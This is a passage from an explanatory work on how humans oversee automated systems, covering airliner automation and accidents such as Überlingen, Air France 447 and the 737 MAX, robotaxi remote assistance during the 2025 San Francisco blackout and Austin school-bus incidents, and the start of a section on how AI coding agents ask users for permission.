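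| Flight engineer | Watched and adjusted engines, fuel and electrical systems | Computers that monitor these systems and warn the pilots | 1980s |

Most of this equipment gathers and analyses information. The autopilot and the flight management computer also control the aircraft, turning the route that the pilots enter before departure into thousands of small adjustments, much as a trading algorithm splits a large order into smaller ones. Airline pilots often fly by hand for only a few minutes around take-off and landing.

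American pilots' unions opposed removing the flight engineer, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new airliners. A crew of two has been the standard for new designs ever since. In cruise, automation makes nearly all steering decisions, while the pilots still decide whether to divert, how to avoid a storm and what to do when equipment fails.

### Limits a pilot can and cannot exceed

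A wing produces lift only if it meets the air at a moderate angle, called the angle of attack. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Flight envelope protection is software that keeps the aircraft within this range.

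On an Airbus A330, the pilot's side-stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In what Airbus calls normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, the pitch of the nose, the bank, the speed and the load on the structure. According to the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the aircraft then cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. The pilot cannot exceed these limits. Even with the stick held fully to one side, for example, the aircraft will not bank beyond 67 degrees.

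Boeing chose soft limits for its 777. If the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can use more force to bank further.

A hard limit helps when a pilot suddenly sees a mountain ahead. The pilot can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will find the steepest safe climb. A soft limit lets the pilot exceed it for a good reason the designers didn't foresee, such as avoiding a collision even if doing so damages the aircraft, but a confused pilot can also exceed it by mistake.

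Both kinds depend on good measurements. When an A330's computers detect that their data may be unreliable, they switch to alternate law, which has fewer protections, or to direct law, which has none. The pilot therefore gains authority when reliable information is scarce.

### Überlingen, 2002: climb or descend

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

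Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that communicates with the equipment on nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will meet. It first announces the traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that they don't tell both crews to climb or both to descend.

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigator, gives the sequence to the second.

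| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Pilot starts to descend; TCAS says "climb" | TCAS says "descend" |
| 21:34:58 | | Pilot starts to descend |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
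| 21:35:24 | TCAS says "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev had five people in the cockpit, including a navigator and a flight engineer. One of them, a copilot with no duties on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS command was "climb". The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

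The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed the machine while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Either plan would have worked by itself. The Boeing had descended 1,110 feet by the time it reached the crossing point, so the Tupolev would have passed safely above it by climbing or even by staying level. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed safely below.

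The controller didn't know what TCAS had advised, because the system didn't report to the ground. The Boeing's crew mentioned its advice only 13 seconds before the collision. The controller was working alone while a colleague rested, a night-time practice that the BFU says the Swiss air traffic company had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the centre's radar and telephone systems, which made a visual collision warning unavailable. The work also kept controllers in Karlsruhe, who had seen the danger, from getting through by phone.

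The crews had no common rule for such a conflict. According to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, pilots were to follow TCAS under American regulations, but the regulations of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, did not address the question. Two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people had narrowly missed each other in January 2001 after a similar conflict. The German broadcaster DW reported that even after Überlingen, Russian officials maintained that pilots should weigh both instructions and decide for themselves, while European officials said that TCAS had priority.

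ICAO ruled in 2003 that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

This rule works because both crews get compatible advice and know that the other crew should follow it, so TCAS doesn't need better judgment than a controller. A pilot who stops to weigh the advisory against the controller's instruction makes the aircraft unpredictable to the other crew, even if the pilot's judgment is good. Similarly, the BFU said in a passage quoted by FlightGlobal that TCAS was designed around a single procedure, which is to follow the advisory. A later version of the software reverses its advice more quickly if the other aircraft moves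 the wrong way.

### Air France 447, 2009: a handover in the dark

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain had left two copilots at the controls of the A330 while he rested. Ice crystals then blocked the Pitot probes, the external tubes that measure air pressure so that computers can calculate the aircraft's speed.

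The A330 has three such probes. Its flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds and discard one that differs too much from the others. If the remaining two also disagree, the computers reject both and switch to alternate law. They do the same if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in a second. Three probes protect against the failure of one, but ice can block them all at once, just as one missing plan later stopped all three of Amazon's Enactors.

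The BEA reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds since handover | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust; a copilot takes control and raises the nose |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | One speed display is correct again; the aircraft has climbed to about 37,000 feet |
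| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds; the copilot applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns; the warning stops within seconds, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 2:12:17 | 132 | The copilot lowers the nose; the warning starts again |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The handover itself left the aircraft flying almost normally. The thrust was slightly low, but the nose was steady, and such blockages generally clear in a minute or two. The pilots mainly needed to hold the nose steady and add some thrust. Instead the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, which cost it speed. If thrust and drag cancel out, a climb of height h reduces the speed from v₁ to

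v₂ = √(v₁² − 2gh)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Starting at 460 knots, a climb of 3,000 feet brings the speed down to about 380 knots. Lift depends on the square of the speed, so the wing produces about a third less of it at the same angle of attack. To stay up, it has to meet the air at a larger angle, and in cruise the stall warning is only about 1.5 degrees away. Drag made the real loss of speed larger.

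The crew never mentioned the stall warning, and the BEA suggests several reasons. The copilot may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, or may have believed that an A330 cannot stall, which is true only in normal law. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot, had disappeared when the speed readings did, then returned, indicating a slight climb.

The stall warning also became misleading. To prevent false warnings, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning below 60 knots. The measured speed fell below 60 knots deep in the stall, so the warning stopped. When the copilot lowered the nose, as a pilot should in a stall, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted.

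Bainbridge's warning about unused skills only partly fits this accident. The two copilots had practised stalls in a simulator, but at low altitude and when they expected them. The BEA describes manual flying at high altitude as non-existent, so the copilots had little skill at that height to lose. Regulators and airlines have since added training in high-altitude handling and in recovery from a full stall.

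Responsibility is still disputed. The BEA's list of causes mostly concerns what the crew did or failed to do, but in May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal found Airbus and Air France "solely and entirely responsible", as quoted in Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. The court convicted both of corporate manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Prosecutors had pointed to poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

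Both companies said they would appeal. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that a lower court had acquitted the manufacturer in 2023. The investigators' account and the court's conflict less than they seem to, because the companies had made the policy decisions on training and probes years before the pilots made the fatal individual decisions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: software that kept coming back

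The automation on Air France 447 disconnected when its data failed, while a program called MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX kept acting on false data.

The MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the angle of attack was high and a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

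On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. All 189 people on board died. The aircraft had had the same trouble on its previous flight, when a third pilot riding in the cockpit helped the crew deal with it by switching off the stabiliser's motor. That crew's report of the fault was incomplete and nobody fixed it, according to *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*, a summary of the Indonesian investigation.

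The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reasoning that a fault would look like a runaway stabiliser, for which pilots already had a procedure. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within a few seconds, although one of its own had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator test. Real crews also had to cope with false stall warnings and conflicting speed readings. An alert meant to show that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, because an error in Boeing's software made it depend on an optional display.

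MCAS had a limit on each action but none on the total. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. If the pilot then adjusted the stabiliser, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later. Suppose that the pilot undoes c degrees of each movement. After n activations, the stabiliser has moved by

n × (2.5 − c)

If a pilot undoes 2 degrees each time, the stabiliser is 5 degrees out of place after ten activations, enough to put the aircraft into a dive, even though the pilot seems to be almost keeping up. Knight Capital's program had a similar flaw, since each of its orders was small and nothing stopped it from sending more.

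After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told pilots how to recognise the problem and to switch off the stabiliser's motor. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched it off, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. American and French investigators agreed about its role but thought the final report should have covered the crew's handling of the speed more fully.

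Aviation authorities grounded the MAX worldwide within days, and the FAA cleared a redesigned version in November 2020. The table shows how Boeing restricted MCAS.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors used | One | Both |
| If the sensors disagree by more than 5.5 degrees | Carries on | Switches off for the rest of the flight |
| Activations | Repeated | One each time the angle of attack becomes too high |
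| Total authority | Enough to overpower the pilots | Never more than a pilot can counter with the control column |

Regulators also required simulator training that covers MCAS. Boeing had earlier tried to avoid this training because it made the aircraft more expensive for airlines to adopt. Boeing kept MCAS, so software still decides when to push the nose down, but it now shuts off when its data look wrong, and a pilot can overcome it by pulling back on the column. That protection depends on a pilot who can take over, which the Air France crew failed to do.

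### Has automation made flying safer?

Flying became much safer during the decades when machines took over most of it. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one per 5.8 million flights.

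Automation is probably part of the reason airliners have become safer. Airbus's accident statistics show fewer fatal losses of control per flight among airliners with envelope protection than among the generation before them. Airbus has an interest in that comparison, though one would expect envelope protection to reduce such accidents. But newer aircraft also have better engines, and many of them fly for airlines with more money for training and maintenance. Weather forecasts, radar coverage and crew coordination improved in the same years.

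Some of the most successful equipment leaves decisions to the pilot. Ground-proximity warning systems sound an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain, but the pilot still has to pull up. Such crashes used to be one of the most common kinds of fatal accident and are now rare among aircraft with modern versions of these systems.

Accident counts are also too small to reveal the effect of any one feature. With an average of seven fatal accidents a year, chance alone will produce yearly counts from about two to twelve, so a device that prevents one crash a year could go unnoticed for a long time. Crashes that software prevented may also leave no record for investigators to study, unlike those it helped to cause. Three accident reports therefore can't show whether automation has done more harm than good, though the long-term trend makes net harm very unlikely.

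### Acting on the warning

The rule adopted after Überlingen still relied on pilots to carry out the machine's order. Airbus removed that step on some aircraft, beginning with the A380 in 2009. If the autopilot is on when TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre while the pilots watch, and they can disconnect it. The pilots are then "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", which removes the delay while they respond and the temptation to question the advisory. This system might not have saved the Tupolev, though, because its crew switched off the part of the autopilot that controls climb and descent in the same second the advisory came.

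Garmin's Autoland goes further and can take over the rest of a flight. Garmin, an American maker of navigation equipment, designed it for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It picks an airport, announces its plans by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes the first use of Autoland in an emergency, over Colorado on 20 December 2025. A twin-engined King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland took over automatically. They were conscious and could have switched it off, but they were in cloud and icing conditions above mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. They let Autoland land the aircraft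 and stayed ready to take over.

Meanwhile the system was announcing "pilot incapacitation" on the radio. The controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio and closed the airport to other traffic. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the pilots had tried to communicate within the system's constraints and described its emergency functions as "binary (all-or-nothing)". The pilots could let the system fly or take over, but they couldn't correct its message while it flew. One successful landing is little evidence of how often the system would fail, but it does show a use that the system's name doesn't suggest. Two capable pilots chose to leave it on because they already had enough to deal with.

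### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly while the other sleeps during the cruise on long flights. Regulators call this extended minimum-crew operations. European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in any jet or in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, although one may briefly leave the controls or take a short nap. The proposed sleep periods would last 120 to 150 minutes, compared with at most 45 for a nap.

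The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study with simulator experiments. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined what an aircraft would lose without its second pilot.

- **Noticing that a pilot is ill.** In a simulation, a colleague took about 90 seconds on average to notice that the other pilot was incapacitated. Cameras and heart monitors are not yet as reliable, particularly when a pilot is only partly impaired.
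- **Catching mistakes.** One pilot who was flying alone during a medical emergency chose an unsuitable airport for the diversion. The crew corrected the choice only after the other pilot came back.
- **Help in an emergency.** Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The experiments found no measurable effect on how crews performed, but few pilots took part, and crews said it was hard to work as a team again.
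- **Toilet breaks.** The pilot at the controls would have to stay strapped in, and healthy people go a little more than two hours between visits on average.

In a real emergency, pilots might not follow a rule that the woken pilot must wait before helping, since most participants found it hard to follow even in the simulator. On Air France 447, the stall warning began 46 seconds after the handover, and the captain, called back from a rest, arrived 97 seconds after it. The two pilots at the controls did not save the aircraft, so a second pilot does not guarantee safety, but a sleeping pilot could hardly be expected to help in so little time.

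The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned equipment, so the study could not judge how well it would compensate. EASA concluded that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. It won't pursue the practice until the technology improves, though it did not conclude that the practice is dangerous. It wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors the pilots and reduces their workload, and to prove it first with two pilots on board. The researchers also expected no economic benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

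ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* reports that transport unions are campaigning to keep two pilots on every flight. Like the unions that defended the flight engineer, they have jobs to protect, but this time the regulator's own research supports their main argument. In the United States, the FAA has even moved towards larger crews for some business jets. In September 2026 it ended a 40-year exemption that had let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citations, a change that affects about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

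More automation is coming even to cockpits that keep two pilots. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is working towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, and that companies demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne in September 2026. Pilots would have more automation to supervise, and would need to know when each system can act and how to stop it.

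## Robotaxis and the people who answer their questions

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. When its software can't interpret a scene, it can stop and wait for help, whereas an airliner has to keep flying while its crew works out what is wrong. In what is called remote assistance, a person in an operations centre looks at the scene through the car's cameras and sends back information or advice. Waiting is usually safe for the passengers, but a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks everyone behind it.

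### Advice on request

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies with self-driving vehicles how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow a flight from start to finish, while its own agents don't watch any particular car.

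According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car's software does all the driving. When it meets an ambiguous scene, it sends a request to an available human agent certified for that kind of question. It sometimes does this even when it could proceed confidently. The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Agents answer in seconds on average, then move on to another car. The software can reject their advice. In one example, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

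Waymo says its software resolves a "vast majority" of requests for help before an agent answers. Those decisions count as automated even though the car sent a request. If the car waits for the agent's answer and acts on it, a person is in the loop.

About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, according to the letter and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for about every 43 cars, although not all the cars are driving at any moment. Roughly half the agents were in the Philippines and the rest were in Arizona and Michigan.

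*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies in its inquiry refused to disclose how often people intervene. Waymo would not disclose how often its cars ask for help or how often an answer changes a car's plan, calling both figures trade secrets. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can calculate what share of decisions the cars make themselves in ambiguous scenes.

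The published figures limit how much people can be doing. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars made about 400,000 trips a week, so agents had at most 1.8 minutes for each. Assuming an answer takes 30 seconds, they could answer at most 3.5 requests per trip, or one every three miles. The true number must be lower, because agents take breaks and some of them also deal with collisions, police and tow trucks. This is far fewer than the thousands of steering corrections in a trip, but the figures don't show whether people settle 1% of the ambiguous scenes or half of them.

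Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars often request help they don't need. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but not to counting the answers that changed a car's plan. Waymo also says that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved. Motional, another of the seven companies, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 but about 6% by early 2026, because its software had become better at changing lanes to avoid them. These are shares of all sessions, so they don't show whether the total fell.

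### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases the software asks a human agent to confirm that the car can cross. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that its cars wait until an agent has dealt with the request. These checks were therefore at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine acts only after a person approves.

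The timeline combines Waymo's account with the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency and the city's police, fire and emergency departments filed jointly.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
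| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city sends out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of trouble with self-driving cars |

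Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the 829 Waymo cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these ended when the car drove on. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It had at first claimed that the number of stops was confidential.

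The city identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle for 41 minutes. The city thinks these figures are too low, because its staff had more urgent things to do than write reports. It also admits that it can't easily separate the harm the cars did from the harm the power cut did.

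Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

Suspending the service stopped new trips, but cars already out still had to find parking or cross the dark area to reach a depot. Waymo later told city officials that it hadn't paused sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

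### When questions arrive faster than answers

If a agents each need m minutes per answer, together they can give a/m answers a minute. When r requests arrive each minute and r is larger than a/m, the queue grows by

r − a/m

requests every minute. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose ten agents take half a minute per answer, so they can handle 20 requests a minute. At 12 requests a minute, cars seldom wait long. At 25, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour it holds 300 requests, and a car that joins it waits 15 minutes. As long as requests keep arriving at that rate, the wait grows without limit.

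In a real fleet the queue eventually stops growing, because a stopped car sends no new requests. Suppose the fleet has 400 cars and each sends a request after every 16 minutes of driving, which gives the 25 requests a minute. The queue settles when 80 cars are stopped, because the other 320 send 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the agents can answer. If dark signals become twice as common and each car sends a request after every 8 minutes of driving, 240 cars end up stopped, three times as many as before.

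Stopped cars can also worsen the problem by blocking other cars. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed robotaxis blocking one another in images from that evening. Agents may then need to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also suspected that companies sort and assign requests poorly when there are too many, which could add to the delays caused by a shortage of agents.

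With the same invented numbers, several changes would keep the queue from growing.

| Change | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 20 | Grows by 5 a minute |
| Three more agents | 25 | 26 | Shrinks slowly |
| Answers take 20 seconds instead of 30 | 25 | 30 | Shrinks |
| Cars ask half as often | 12.5 | 20 | Shrinks |

A company can also put fewer cars on the road. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary.

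A car's behaviour while it waits also matters. Aurora says that if nobody answers, its trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Some of Waymo's cars stayed at the junction. Waymo describes its cars as level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering association, which means that within set limits they never need a driver to take over. Smith says that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over.

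### Fewer questions

Waymo mainly chose to reduce how often its cars send requests to human agents. Its staff can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests about dark signals and can "navigate more decisively", in Waymo's words. This moves individual decisions about crossing from agents to software. Waymo also added an alert for sudden rises in these requests so that staff can respond sooner. On 20 December, staff suspended the service about 55 minutes after the surge began.

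Whether it is safe to drop the checks depends on how often the agents rejected the car's plan, which is one of the figures Waymo keeps secret. The checks added little besides delay if the agents nearly always confirmed the plan, but if they often held a car back, fewer checks mean less protection. The 7,000 crossings don't settle the question, because Waymo hasn't said how many of them involved an agent.

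Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's explanation supports this. The company introduced the checks when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Like Citigroup's relaxed price control, the checks were a policy decision that nobody had revisited as circumstances changed.

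City officials want Waymo to have more remote staff, as well as cars that need their help less often. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 30 seconds the law allows for answering an emergency call with the roughly 50 minutes a dispatcher had spent on the line, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Mahmood wanted Waymo to be able to add staff quickly in an emergency. Waymo apologised and said it had given its hotline staff more training. It still put the number of remote agents at about 70, and it declined to give the ratio of agents to cars in operation or to say when its capacity would increase.

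### The school bus in Austin

More agents would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they would not have prevented an empty Waymo car from passing a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, three weeks later. On the morning of 12 January 2026, the bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. Texas law requires other drivers to stop. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to do so, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

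The car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no collision, and nobody was hurt.

Markey's office takes this as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The assurance is more plausible when an agent suggests a path, because the car's sensors can detect a cyclist in the way. It is less plausible in a case like the one in Austin, where the agent gave a wrong answer about what was in the car's view. The software had sent the question because it couldn't settle it, so it had little basis for overruling the answer.

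Markey's office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the agent an outdated picture. Neither explanation fits well, because the agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and the usual delay from Waymo's American centres is about 150 milliseconds, far too short to matter when the bus was still loading. Waymo judges its agents on speed as well as accuracy, which could encourage hasty answers, but the NTSB has not yet said why this agent was wrong.

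The consequences of an error also differ between the two cities. A car that waits too long for a school bus might delay other drivers by half a minute, but one that goes too early could kill a child. In a blackout, a car that waits too long at a dead traffic light can hold up an ambulance. It would therefore make sense to require more certainty before a car passes a possible school bus, for instance by requiring two agents to agree, even while dropping checks elsewhere.

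Before the agent's mistake, Texas officials had reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses since the start of the school year (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Waymo said a software fault had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. It issued an update, but Austin's school district reported five more cases in November. On 10 December, Waymo told regulators it was recalling 3,067 cars for another software change. The January incident came a month later, and the NTSB knows of another incident two days after that.

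The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. That decision put the car on the same streets as the buses, regardless of who is legally to blame for the agent's answer. But human drivers on that street did no better, since five other vehicles also passed the bus.

### Driving from a distance

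Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, gives its remote staff more control. The table is based on the companies' letters to Markey.

| Company | What remote staff normally do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | No, but they can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, or nudge the car a short way | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
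| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | No |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres, or approve ones outside the car's usual behaviour | No |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No |

Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort. Staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. Waymo says that as of February 2026 it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training.

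Remote driving would be useful for a stuck car that would otherwise have to wait for someone to fetch it. But each remote driver can handle only one car at a time, so it would do little for hundreds of stopped cars at once. It also depends much more on a fast connection than advice does. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car at 10 mph moves about 1.3 metres, and one at 65 mph moves nearly 9, which is a good reason for Tesla's speed limit. The same delay hardly matters for advice, as long as the car checks the advice against its sensor data before acting on it.

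### New rules and a freeway ban

After the San Francisco power cut, Missy Cummings of George Mason University said regulators needed to address how companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls them the most significant update since the DMV first permitted driverless vehicles in 2018.

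California's autonomous vehicle rules set standards for remote staff (Used Car News, *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*). They also require companies to report system failures and vehicles that get stuck (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). Since 1 July, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond.

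Better remote staff can help only if the car contacts them. On 11 November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo's cars from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Another had tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said that nobody was injured on Highway 101 and that there were no collisions.

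Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that it had halted them in California. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company recalled its cars on 20 November for a software update to address both closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand.

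The press accounts don't establish whether any of these cars requested help from an agent. A car sends a request only if its software recognises that a scene is ambiguous. If the software wrongly classifies a closed lane as open, it sends no request, and having more agents won't help. Hogan adds that drivers handle such scenes partly by reading other people's intentions, and that there is often no written rule for doing this.

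InsideEVs, which published Hogan's article, reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, it would need about 465 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because it expects requests per mile to keep falling. But requests could still surge again in a power cut, when hundreds of cars in one city may send the same question within minutes. Waymo therefore has to staff for its busiest hour or make sure its cars can get out of the way without an answer.

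## AI agents that write software and act on computers

Coding agents write and test software on a user's computer. Unlike robotaxis, they have traditionally asked permission even for routine steps, such as changing a file. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), and Anthropic says Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At that scale, asking people about every step takes a great deal of their attention.

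### How a coding agent works

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it. The model receives the user's request and a list of tools, which might let it read a file, edit one or run a command. The model proposes an action using one of these tools, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then proposes the next action. If a test fails, for example, the model receives the error message and may propose another edit. This loop ends when the model produces a final report instead of an action.

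People can step in at several points in an agent's work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits before the agent started, worked out a plan with it, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the result. While an agent runs, a person can approve or refuse an action it proposes, or interrupt it.

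Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice for delivery. The agent takes 60 actions. It reads or searches files 34 times, edits them 14 times and runs tests 9 times. It also downloads two software packages from the internet and uploads the finished change to the copy of the program that the whole team uses. The downloads and the upload are the risky actions, because they reach beyond the developer's own project.

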